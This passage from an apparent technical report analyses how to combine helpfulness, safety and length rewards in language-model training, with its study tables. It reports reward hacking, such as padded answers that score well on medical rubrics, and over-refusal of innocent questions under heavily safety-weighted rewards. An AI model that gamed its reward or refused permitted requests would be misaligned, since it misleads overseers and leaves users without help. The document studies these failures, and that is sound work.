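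Developers who only need to rank responses don't need a formula to combine the scores. They can sort by safety and break ties by helpfulness. But decimal scores almost never tie, so helpfulness would rarely affect the ranking. For example, a useless response with a predicted safety of 3.71 would rank above an excellent one with 3.70.

Treating small differences as ties can make the preferences circular. Suppose safety scores within 0.2 points of each other count as equal:

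| Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3 |
| B | 3.15 | 2 |
| C | 3.30 | 1 |

A beats B and B beats C, because each pair counts as equally safe and the winner is more helpful. But C beats A, because C is 0.3 points safer. These preferences aren't transitive, so A, B and C can't be ranked. Rounding the safety scores to whole numbers prevents such cycles, but 3.49 and 3.51 then count as a full point apart.

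Strict priority is even harder to apply to policies. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so every policy has some risk of an unsafe response. If one policy's risk is one in a million and another's is one in two million, strict priority favours the second policy even if that policy never answers a question. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, under which a small enough risk of a bad outcome is acceptable for a better chance of a good one.

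The Department describes lexicographic ordering as one of several methods that don't allow compensation, but says the method has contributed little to public decisions.

### A curved transformation

A team from the University of Chicago and Google proposed changing the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the reward

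u = log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂) + … + log σ(rₙ − refₙ)

Here rᵢ is the response's score on attribute i, refᵢ is the score of a reference response, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. They derive this formula in four steps:

1. A response counts as good on an attribute if a person would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − ref).
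2. The aim is to write like the starting model, but favour good responses. The probability of each response should therefore be proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by its probability of being good.
3. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has a strength of 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^u. This matches the aim if u is the logarithm of the probability of being good.
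4. With several attributes, a response should be good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum in the formula.

The independence in step 4 means that, for a given response, judging it helpful doesn't change the chance that a person also judges it harmless. Helpful responses can still be more or less harmful on average than unhelpful ones.

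Wang and colleagues need to assume independence because separate reward models don't show how often two judgements agree. When a response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two attributes, the chance that it is good on both is 81% if the judgements are independent and 90% if they always agree. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness would probably violate the assumption, since annotators' errors on the two are related.

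The transformation can separate responses that tie on the raw sum. In this example, the scores show how far each response is above or below the reference:

| Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Transformed sum | Probability of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.13 − 0.13 = −0.25 | 78% |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | −0.01 − 1.31 = −1.32 | 27% |

The second response gains almost nothing from its very high helpfulness, because a score of 2 already gives an 88% chance of being good on that attribute.

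The transformed reward is still an additive value function, since each term depends on only one attribute. It therefore keeps mutual preferential independence, but its indifference curves are no longer straight, as they are for a linear weighted sum. More helpfulness can still make up for less safety, but only up to a limit, because the helpfulness term can never exceed 0. If safety falls from 2 to below about 1.24, no amount of helpfulness can bring the total back to −0.25.

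This protection is much weaker for responses that are poor on both attributes, because the curve is almost straight far below the reference. A response with −3 for helpfulness and −6 for safety gets −9.05, while one with −4 and −5 gets −9.02. One extra point of helpfulness therefore nearly makes up for a one-point loss of safety.

The transformed sum also shares the other limits of additive rewards. It ranks the working spyware instructions above the vague remark if both are equally unsafe, and it gives a policy no extra credit when its good qualities occur together.

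To test the transformation, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They compared the transformed sum with the best of several weighted sums of the raw scores, whose helpfulness weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both attributes. The transformed sum did better in PPO training and in choosing the best of up to 191 responses.

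The gain probably had two causes. When the policy stayed close to the starting model, it had little opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward, so the gain probably came from limiting compensation. With more training, the raw sum did much worse, apparently because the policy had learned to exploit those flaws. For example, models trained on a single raw reward overused lists or told users to consult a professional.

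The measure of success suits this method because it depends only on whether a response is good on both attributes, not on how good it is. The experiment also used small models and had no human judges for the final comparison. It is therefore better evidence that the transformation reduces how much one attribute can make up for the other than that people prefer the resulting trade-off.

The method has no explicit weights, but the reference scores have a similar effect. A lower reference for helpfulness makes further gains in helpfulness count for less, so training focuses more on safety. The developer still has to decide what level of each attribute is good enough.

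### Hurdles and gates

A hurdle is a minimum level that a response must reach before its other scores count. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues describe how a Belgian engineering student used one in 1993 to choose a second-hand sports car. He rejected six of the 14 cars on his list because of their brakes and road-holding before comparing the rest, reasoning that a powerful engine is useless in a race if the chassis isn't good enough. His choices fit a minimum of 2 out of 4 on both attributes. He rejected the cheapest car on the list because its low price couldn't make up for its poor brakes.

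The Department recommends hurdles partly because they can restore preferential independence. If a hurdle removes every unsafe response in the spyware example, more helpfulness is better among the rest, and a weighted sum may be able to rank them.

A developer can use a hurdle in training by multiplying the weighted sum by a gate, which is 1 if the response reaches the minimum and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. Its rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones. A response gets a reward of 0 if it scores below half credit on any essential criterion, or if it gets only partial credit on two or more.

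For example, a rubric for a photographed restaurant bill might give 3 points for the correct total, which is essential, 2 for listing the dishes, and 1 for naming the currency. Under a weighted sum, a response that gives only the correct total scores 3, and so does one that lists the dishes and names the currency but gets the total wrong. The gate reduces the score of the response with the wrong total to 0 and leaves the other at 3.

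Yu and colleagues compared their method with training on a check of the final answer alone, using the same 30-billion-parameter model. These are its average scores on 15 tests, compared with 73.5 before training:

| Training data | Final answer only | Gated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains can't show how much the gate contributed, because the new method also adds criteria and rescales their scores. The tests cover mathematics, counting and reading documents, so they provide little evidence about safety.

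The rescaling can change which responses pass the gate. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two responses score 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion. Both pass, and the formula rescales their scores to 0.5 and 1. If a third response to the same question scores 0.4, the formula rescales the three scores to 0, 0.33 and 1, and the response that scored 0.6 now fails. The Department considers a threshold valid if it is set independently for an accepted reason, such as safety, but warns of unforeseen bias if it depends on how the options score.

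Judging errors also have larger effects. The model that applies the rubric was right on 95.0% of criteria. If a response meets three essential criteria, and the judge independently marks each one as failed by mistake 5% of the time, the response loses its whole reward 14% of the time. In a weighted sum, each mistake would remove only the points for that criterion.

### What a gate does to responses that fail

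A gate gives every failing response the same reward. The vague remark about spyware and the working instructions both get 0, although the instructions are worse. This is still better than a weighted sum, which ranks the instructions above the remark.

With a gate, preferential independence therefore holds only among responses that pass. If two responses pass, the more helpful one gets a higher reward. If both fail, they get the same reward, however helpful they are. In an additive value function, greater helpfulness would have to add value in the first case but not in the second, so the function can't represent a gated reward across all responses.

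Equal rewards can also stall training. If all eight responses to a prompt fail and get the same reward, GRPO can't move the model towards the less harmful ones. A developer can avoid this by giving failing responses different negative rewards, such as −1 for the vague remark and −5 for the working instructions. Every failing response still scores below every passing one, as long as passing responses can't score below 0.

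A softer version applies the hurdle to one attribute instead of the total. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents, which are language models that use software tools, on a weighted sum of helpfulness and three kinds of safety: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, and what it tells the user. If an agent breaks a non-negotiable criterion for one attribute, it gets a penalty score on that attribute but keeps its scores on the other three.

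High scores on the other attributes can still make up for the penalty. Each attribute's score normally ranges from −1 to 1. If the penalty is −1, the weights are equal, and the other three scores are perfect, the total is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. A non-negotiable criterion therefore doesn't limit the total, despite its name.

### Limits on average harm

A developer can also place a limit on the policy instead of on each response. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses people's comparisons to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. Training then maximises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score, called the cost, at or below a limit d.

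Such a limit makes sense only if the cost has a meaningful zero. Comparisons can show that one response is more harmful than another, but not whether either is acceptable. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a cost model that also learns from labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if its cost is 0 or less.

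To apply the limit, Safe RLHF maximises the average of

helpfulness − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is a weight that changes during training, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the average cost is below the limit, λ can fall. At any moment the reward is therefore a linear weighted sum of helpfulness and cost, and more helpfulness can make up for more harm. The difference is that the developer chooses the limit and the training process finds the weight.

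Because the limit applies to the average cost, very safe responses can also make up for harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this limit as a relaxed version of a limit on the cost of each response.

A limit on the average also violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom called independence. Suppose the limit is 0, and a developer has to choose between two policies:

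| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 |
| Bold | 5 | 2 |
| Cautious, but refuses half the time | 0.5 | −1 |
| Bold, but refuses half the time | 2.5 | 0 |

Here a refusal has a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −2. Without refusals, the developer must choose the cautious policy, because the bold one exceeds the limit. If both policies refuse half the time, the bold one meets the limit and is more helpful, so the developer switches to it. Adding the same share of refusals to both policies should not reverse the preference between them. No reward for single responses, however complicated, has an average that ranks the policies as the developer does in both cases.

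Several later methods tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and adds a requirement that the model meet it with high confidence. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This makes it harder for many very safe responses to offset a few very harmful ones.

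A model may also break the limit during training and meet it only at the end, which matters if people see its responses before then. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that keeps the policy within its limits throughout training, with high probability. The guarantee also covers the slightly altered policies that the method tests to collect feedback.

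### Absolute limits and needless refusals

One argument for absolute limits is that a response may benefit one person and harm another. Instructions for using spyware on a partner help the user but harm the partner, who gets nothing in return. Adding the benefit and the harm together treats the user's gain as if it made up for the partner's loss.

Errors in the reward model are another reason to require a minimum safety score. If helpfulness can make up for harm, a policy can be rewarded for a harmful response because the reward model overrates its helpfulness. With a minimum, an inflated helpfulness score can't offset a failing safety score. This still depends on accurate safety scores, but a developer can check those separately.

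The main argument against absolute limits is that almost any useful response carries some risk. Someone who asks for the dose of a common painkiller could misuse the answer, and someone who follows a recipe could get cut or burned. If no benefit can justify any risk, the best policy is to refuse such requests. Refusing can also cause harm, for example if someone asks what to do after an accidental overdose. A safety score that always rates refusals as harmless doesn't count this harm.

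Loye and colleagues give an extreme example of what can happen when safety alone decides. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, with different rewards and measured how often it behaved unsafely and how accurately it used tools:

| Training | Average risk | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward from simple rules about refusals and tool use | 24.6% | 0.0% |
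| Reward from a safe-or-unsafe verdict | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| DPO with pairs chosen by the RUBAS reward | 6.9% | 0.0% |

Strict priority for safety would favour the last model, which is useless. All three models with 0% accuracy, including this one, had broken down in training. They were safer largely because they mostly repeated text or failed to call any tools.

These were training failures rather than deliberate refusals, and simple rewards don't always cause them. With the same rule-based reward, Qwen3-8B kept a tool-use accuracy of 80.8%, slightly above the 79.5% it reached with RUBAS, but its average risk was higher (24.2% compared with 15.9%). Loye and colleagues argue that coarse rewards can encourage excessive refusals, but the tool-use test measures this only indirectly.

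Training Qwen3-8B without the helpfulness term in the RUBAS reward lowered tool-use accuracy by 2.1 points and slightly improved safety. This suggests that rewarding helpfulness made the model more useful but slightly less safe, the kind of trade-off that strict priority for safety would rule out.

A developer can combine the two approaches by setting a safety threshold that rules out severe harms, such as instructions for poisoning someone, and allowing trade-offs among responses that pass it. If the threshold is too high, the model refuses harmless requests, and if it is too low, helpfulness can make up for serious risks.

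Sometimes a better response makes the trade-off unnecessary. Loye and colleagues compared how models responded when a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of them deleted files that the user might have needed. The RUBAS model asked for confirmation first, which avoided the risk without refusing the request.

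## How can the conditions be tested on preference data?

Ordinary preference data can't easily show whether the value of one attribute depends on another, because the attributes vary together. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that the preferred answers were usually longer and that popular answers tended to score lower on safety. A developer can't tell from such data alone whether people would value length as much if every answer were safe. A factorial design avoids this problem by including every combination of attribute levels.

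### Eight versions of each response

Two levels each of helpfulness, length and safety give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of a response. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. The safe versions recommend spraying foam from the ground, and the unsafe ones recommend climbing a ladder and hitting the nest with a broom. The more helpful versions also explain how to stop the wasps from coming back. The long versions contain extra sentences that add no information.

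Eight versions make 28 pairs, of which 12 differ in one attribute, 12 in two and 4 in all three. Raters choose the better response in each pair, and the developer repeats the exercise with many prompts.

Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), the standard analysis assumes that a person's earlier choices don't affect later ones, and that it doesn't matter which option comes first. A rater who saw all 28 pairs for one prompt would soon notice which sentences change, so each rater should see only a few pairs per prompt. But order often does matter. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI policy, people chose the first of two proposals 55.8% of the time. If each response comes first in half of its comparisons, the tendency to choose the first option doesn't favour any attribute level.

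v. Winterfeldt and Fischer recommend easy choices that give people every opportunity to violate a condition. The two levels of each attribute should therefore be far apart.

### Does each edit change only one attribute?

A language model can write the eight versions, but it may change more than the developer asked for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect edits of a single attribute intractable and treats a language model's rewrites as approximations.

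*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel, and corrected the typos as well. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the increase had come from the corrected typos rather than the first letter.

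Reversing an edit is a useful check. If the reward doesn't return to its original level, the edit probably changed something besides the intended attribute. Reber and colleagues also use this second rewrite to correct for accidental changes, by comparing rewritten texts only with other rewritten texts. They prove that this gives the right average effect if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and don't interact with the other attributes. The second assumption is a form of additivity, so a developer who is looking for interactions can't rely on the proof alone.

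A more direct check is to have separate raters score each version on all three attributes without knowing what the developer changed. The average helpfulness rating should differ between the more and less helpful versions, but hardly at all between long and short ones or between safe and unsafe ones.

Length needs particular care because it can come from repetition or from insightful detail, and insightful detail also makes a response more helpful. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* count a response as verbose in either case. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on the two cases separately. In 50 pairs the longer answer contained mostly filler, and in others it was more complete. The Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter answer in the filler pairs, but chose the more complete answer 96% of the time in the others. A single estimate for "length" would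 have combined these two results.

### Four tests

| Test | What raters compare | Condition | Sign of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Responses that differ in one attribute | Each attribute is preferentially independent | The preferred level changes when another attribute changes |
| Trade-off | Responses that differ in two attributes | Each pair of attributes is preferentially independent | The choice changes when the third attribute changes |
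| Fit | All 28 pairs | Rewards are additive on the Bradley–Terry scale | Interaction terms improve the predictions |
| Gamble | Policies that differ only in which levels occur together | Additive independence | Raters prefer one policy |

Four of the 28 pairs differ only in length, one for each combination of helpfulness and safety. The test for **reversal** is whether raters prefer the same length in all four. Conjoint studies usually report an attribute's average effect across all levels of the others, which can hide a reversal. If the longer response wins 70% of comparisons in one case and 35% in another, it wins 52.5% on average, and length seems to matter little. The test therefore needs the effect of length with the other attributes at fixed levels, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) calls the conditional effect.

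Researchers can test preferential independence by having raters choose between a helpful but long response and a less helpful but short one, once when both are safe and once when both are unsafe. If raters choose the more helpful response only when both are safe, their trade-off between helpfulness and length depends on safety, which violates preferential independence as Keeney defines it.

With two levels, this test detects only changes large enough to reverse the choice. To measure the exchange rate, the developer can add filler to the helpful response until raters choose it half the time. Suppose this takes 200 words when both responses are safe and 80 when both are unsafe. With 140 words of filler, most raters would then choose the helpful response when both are safe and the short one when both are unsafe.

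**Fit.** The developer fits two Bradley–Terry models to all the choices. Let H, L and S be 1 for the higher level of helpfulness, length and safety, and 0 for the lower level. The simpler model is

log-odds of choosing A over B = β₁ΔH + β₂ΔL + β₃ΔS

where Δ means A's value minus B's. The larger model adds four interaction terms:

γ₁Δ(HL) + γ₂Δ(HS) + γ₃Δ(LS) + γ₄Δ(HLS)

Here Δ(HL) is the product of H and L for A minus the same product for B. The larger model has seven coefficients, which are enough to give each of the eight versions its own reward because only differences between rewards matter. If the simpler model is right, twice the larger model's improvement in log-likelihood will exceed 9.5 only about 5% of the time in a large sample.

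*Governing Artificial Intelligence* checked additivity in a similar way for policy proposals with three attributes. It found a modest interaction between safety objectives and government authority (p = 0.03) and no significant interaction among all three attributes.

The developer should also test the fitted model on new pairs. Yntema and Klem, who modelled how pilots judge landing conditions, gave each pilot 40 pairs of conditions and compared the choices with those the pilot's utility function implied.

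The developer can test additive independence by asking raters to choose between two assistants, one following policy A and the other policy B. Policy A is equally likely to give a response that is both helpful and safe or one that is neither. Policy B is equally likely to give a response that is only helpful or one that is only safe. Additive independence requires raters to be indifferent between the two. An even split among raters can hide firm preferences in both directions, so the developer should ask each rater several such questions.

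Preferences can pass the other tests and fail the test of additive independence. In 1971 von Winterfeldt studied students' preferences for apartments with 14 attributes, and tested independence where he doubted that it held. The students' preferences between apartments with known attributes were additive, but in the same cases their preferences between gambles violated additive independence.

### An invented example

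Suppose a developer replaces helpfulness with correctness and collects 200 comparisons between a longer and a shorter response. In half of them both responses are correct, and in the other half both are wrong. These results are invented:

| Both responses are | Longer response wins | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 35% | −0.62 | 0.21 |

The log-odds are ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 0.85 and ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62, a gap of 1.47. With n comparisons and a winning share p, the standard error of the log-odds is 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)). The standard error of the gap is √(0.22² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.30, so the gap is almost five times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

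The gap shows an interaction. A reversal also requires the two shares to be on opposite sides of 50%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 79% for correct responses and 26% to 44% for wrong ones. The first is entirely above 50% and the second entirely below it, so the data support a reversal.

This calculation treats the 200 comparisons as independent. If each rater contributes ten answers to each row, and answers by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the gap rises to as much as 0.42. The gap would still be 3.5 times its standard error.

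A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the attributes are independent, because the sample may be too small. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) addresses this with an equivalence test, which treats an interaction as negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 percentage points of zero. With 100 comparisons per row and shares near 50%, the interval extends about 12 points on either side of the estimate. Even if the observed difference were zero, the developer would need about 540 comparisons per row to pass.

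### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Some interactions depend on the scale of the reward. Suppose four responses have these rewards:

| | Short | Long | Gain from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer response wins 73% of the time when both responses are wrong and 95% of the time when both are correct. With enough data, the fit test would detect this interaction between length and correctness. But the interaction is removable, because taking logarithms makes the rewards additive without changing the order of the responses, as it does for the multiplicative utility function. The logarithms of the rewards are 0 and 0.69 for the wrong responses and 1.10 and 1.79 for the correct ones, so length adds 0.69 in both cases.

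A transformation that preserves the order of the options cannot remove a reversal in preference. If people prefer the longer of two correct responses but the shorter of two wrong ones, both preferences remain after any such transformation, and no additive function can represent them. The same is true if the side of a trade-off that people prefer changes with a third attribute. Conjoint measurement, which Krantz and Tversky applied to psychology in 1971, uses only the order of the options, so its tests give the same result on every scale that preserves that order.

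Careless answers can also create an interaction without a reversal. If raters pay less attention when both responses are wrong, their choices will split closer to 50/50 between the longer and shorter responses, and length will seem to matter less. But random errors alone can't turn a majority for the longer response into a majority for the shorter one.

v. Winterfeldt and Fischer warn that tests can rule out a model but never prove it, because the conditions usually cover infinitely many possible options. For one person's ranking of the eight versions, though, the reversal and trade-off tests are enough. If the ranking passes both, each attribute has a better level and the attributes have a fixed order of importance. The only open question is whether the most important attribute outweighs the other two together. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 fit if it does, and weights of 4, 3 and 2 fit if it doesn't.

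A removable interaction is harmless for ranking responses, but a developer who uses PPO also needs the gamble test.

### When raters disagree

Pooling answers from different raters can hide a violation. Suppose half the raters choose the longer of two correct responses 80% of the time, but the longer of two wrong ones only 20% of the time. For the other half, these figures are 20% and 80%. The pooled share is 50% in both cases, so length seems not to matter, even though every rater's preference about length reverses between correct and wrong responses.

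Pooling can also create a false violation if different raters judge different pairs. Suppose some raters choose the longer response 90% of the time and others 20% of the time, whether or not it is correct. If the first group gives 80% of the answers about correct responses but only 30% of those about wrong ones, the longer response wins 76% of the time among correct responses and 41% among wrong ones. The preference for length appears to reverse, although no rater's preference depends on correctness. This uneven split could happen if raters can skip pairs, and the developer can prevent it by assigning pairs at random.

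Even with random assignment, comparing every response with the same baseline can make attributes appear to interact when they don't. Suppose half the raters care only about length and half only about helpfulness. They choose the response they consider better 88% of the time, and choose at random if the two are equal on the attribute they care about. Against a short, unhelpful baseline, a response that is only longer or only more helpful wins 69% of the time. The log-odds are 0.8 in each case, so an additive model predicts 1.6 for a response that is both longer and more helpful. But every rater considers that response better, so it wins 88% of the time and its log-odds are 2.0. The 28-pair design would show that this isn't an interaction, because the longer response also wins 69% of the time when both responses are helpful.

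*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset and found that the weight given to length differed consistently from person to person. However, a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate each person's weight well. To estimate the 1.47 gap in the invented example for one rater with a standard error of 0.5, a developer would need that person to make about 37 comparisons in which both responses are correct and 37 in which both are wrong.

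Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to divide raters into groups, such as experts and beginners. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) describes a test that compares a model with the same weights for every group to one whose weights can differ between groups.

### Published tests

As of October 2026, no known published study directly tests preferential or additive independence in people's preferences between language model responses, though some studies address parts of the question.

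*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies a version of the fit test to human votes from Compar:IA, a French site for comparing language models. It adds differences in formatting, length and vocabulary to a Bradley–Terry model and tests ten interactions involving formatting. But the responses come from different models and may differ in many other ways. Interactions between formatting features also don't show how people combine helpfulness with safety. Other studies assume additivity. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), the final model of human votes for one dataset adds up differences in citations and other features without interaction terms, so it can't detect a violation of additivity.

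Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, studied length and correctness together, but measured how well people spot errors rather than which response they prefer. They showed 24 people 15 responses to reasoning questions, seven of which had a wrong conclusion, and asked whether each response was correct. These are the estimated chances of a right judgement:

| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
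|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The value of a response's length might depend on whether the response is correct, since length seems to matter more when the response is wrong. The evidence is weak because the estimates are imprecise and the questions differed across lengths.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a reward model in *One Bias After Another*. They gave five reward models correct and wrong answers, with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In their view, a good reward model should prefer the direct version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. A reward model that met this standard would violate preferential independence, because its preference between direct and hedged wording would depend on whether the answer was correct.

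The table shows how often each model preferred the direct version on two sets of questions:

| Reward model | MMLU, correct | MMLU, wrong | PlausibleQA, correct | PlausibleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 64% | 62% | 71% | 69% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 100% | 97% | 98% | 94% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 100% | 94% | 95% | 76% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 96% | 72% | 85% | 37% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 100% | 98% | 99% | 92% |

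The columns for correct answers include only questions on which the model had ranked the correct answer first. In most cases the models preferred the direct version whether the answer was right or wrong, which is what a fixed weight would produce. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set across the experiment's four question sets, only AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA showed a reversal, usually preferring hedging in wrong answers.

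Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each model's internal state that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones. Afterward, 14 of the 20 combinations showed the reversal. A strong general preference for direct answers may therefore have hidden a weaker preference that depends on correctness. These results are from reward models and don't show whether people's preferences reverse in the same way.

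The length experiment doesn't fully test whether length and correctness interact. On school mathematics problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. The experiment had no verbose wrong answers, so it can't show whether the model penalises length equally in correct and wrong answers.

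## How much is lost when a weighted sum is used anyway?

Even when preferences violate the conditions for a weighted sum, the sum often ranks existing responses nearly as well as a more accurate formula would. The loss can be much larger when a developer trains a model to maximise the sum, because training favours responses that score higher than they should.

### Why a wrong formula can still rank well

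Keeney defended simple formulas in 1975 because an analyst could obtain them by asking a few questions that a person can reasonably answer. For about four attributes or more, he considered only the additive and multiplicative forms practical. When their assumptions don't hold exactly, he wrote, it "may be a good approximation" to assume that they do. He also suggested using different functions for separate regions, which for a reward model might mean one formula for safe responses and another for unsafe ones. But he gave no figures for the approximation error, and his formulas allow a curved function for each attribute, which a linear weighted sum does not.

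The approximation can be very good. Take the earlier utility function for accuracy and clarity, u = 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂, and suppose raters score each attribute from 0 to 4, with u₁ and u₂ equal to the scores divided by 4. The 25 combinations of scores make 300 pairs. A sum with equal weights puts none of these pairs in the wrong order, but it ties 20 pairs on which the person has a preference, such as (2, 2) and (4, 0). If all 25 combinations are equally common, the sum accounts for 96% of the variation in utility. The fit is this close because the product term mostly makes utility rise when either attribute improves, and a sum can reproduce that.

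Even the earlier reversal, in which detail improves a correct response and makes a wrong one worse, may barely show in the overall fit. Suppose the value of a response is

correctness + (0.2 × correctness − 0.4) × verbosity

If all combinations of scores from 0 to 4 are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum again accounts for 96% of the variation, because correctness matters much more than length. But this sum gives verbosity a weight of zero, so it doesn't help in choosing between a long and a short response that are equally correct.

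The weights don't have to be exact either. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even a sum with equal weights can predict well if each attribute counts in the right direction. Suppose two attributes have equal variance and should have equal weights, but a developer doubles one of the weights. The new totals have a correlation of 0.95 with the right ones if the attributes are uncorrelated, and 0.98 if the attributes have a correlation of 0.5.

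Results from real ratings also support the defence. In the hotel reviews that Kitch and Shah analysed, using a weighted sum accounted for only about 17% of the prediction error. The larger HelpSteer2 reward model, which used a linear weighted sum, scored 92.0% overall on RewardBench in June 2024, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. On the benchmark's optional "prior sets", which Wang and colleagues reported separately, the HelpSteer2 model scored only 67.4%, compared with 78.2% for a Cohere model.

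The 92.0% result shows that a weighted sum can rank responses well. We can't tell from it how much accuracy the model lost by using a sum, because Wang and colleagues didn't report results for the same model with a richer formula, and they had chosen the weights on the same benchmark.

### Why training is a harder test

RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses. In training, the model produces new ones and moves towards those with high totals, so errors that were rare in the original data can become common.

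In the example of accuracy and clarity, a response with scores of (4, 0.1) has a higher sum than one with scores of (2, 2) (4.1 vs. 4.0). But its utility is lower (0.32 vs. 0.40). If accuracy is easy to improve and clarity is hard, training on the sum will push the model towards such lopsided responses, even if the original data contain hardly any.

Exact weights also matter more when attributes conflict. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, scored a language model's responses with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order only 26% of the time, and their scores had a rank correlation of about −0.65. If two attributes have a Pearson correlation of −0.65 and should be weighted equally, doubling one weight gives totals that have a correlation of only 0.81 with the correct totals.

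Training can also exploit an error in a single attribute's scores, and no method of combining scores would fully correct it. When Lee and colleagues gave harmlessness a large weight, models trained on HH-RLHF prompts refused to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model for harmlessness gave these refusals high scores, while another one that the team had not used in training penalised them.

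### An experiment with medical rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most direct evidence of what can be lost by training with a weighted sum. The team trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with long rubrics. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, and trained each model three times with each main type of reward.

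They then measured coverage and appropriateness on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each prompt, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and the team kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, while another model, Doubao-mini, scored the responses during training.

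Training the 4B model on a weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

LLM judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 66% of the pairs that weren't ties, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

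The team could predict this problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Under the weighted sum, merely naming an item from the rubric raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model could therefore gain more by mentioning extra items than it lost by omitting the most important one.

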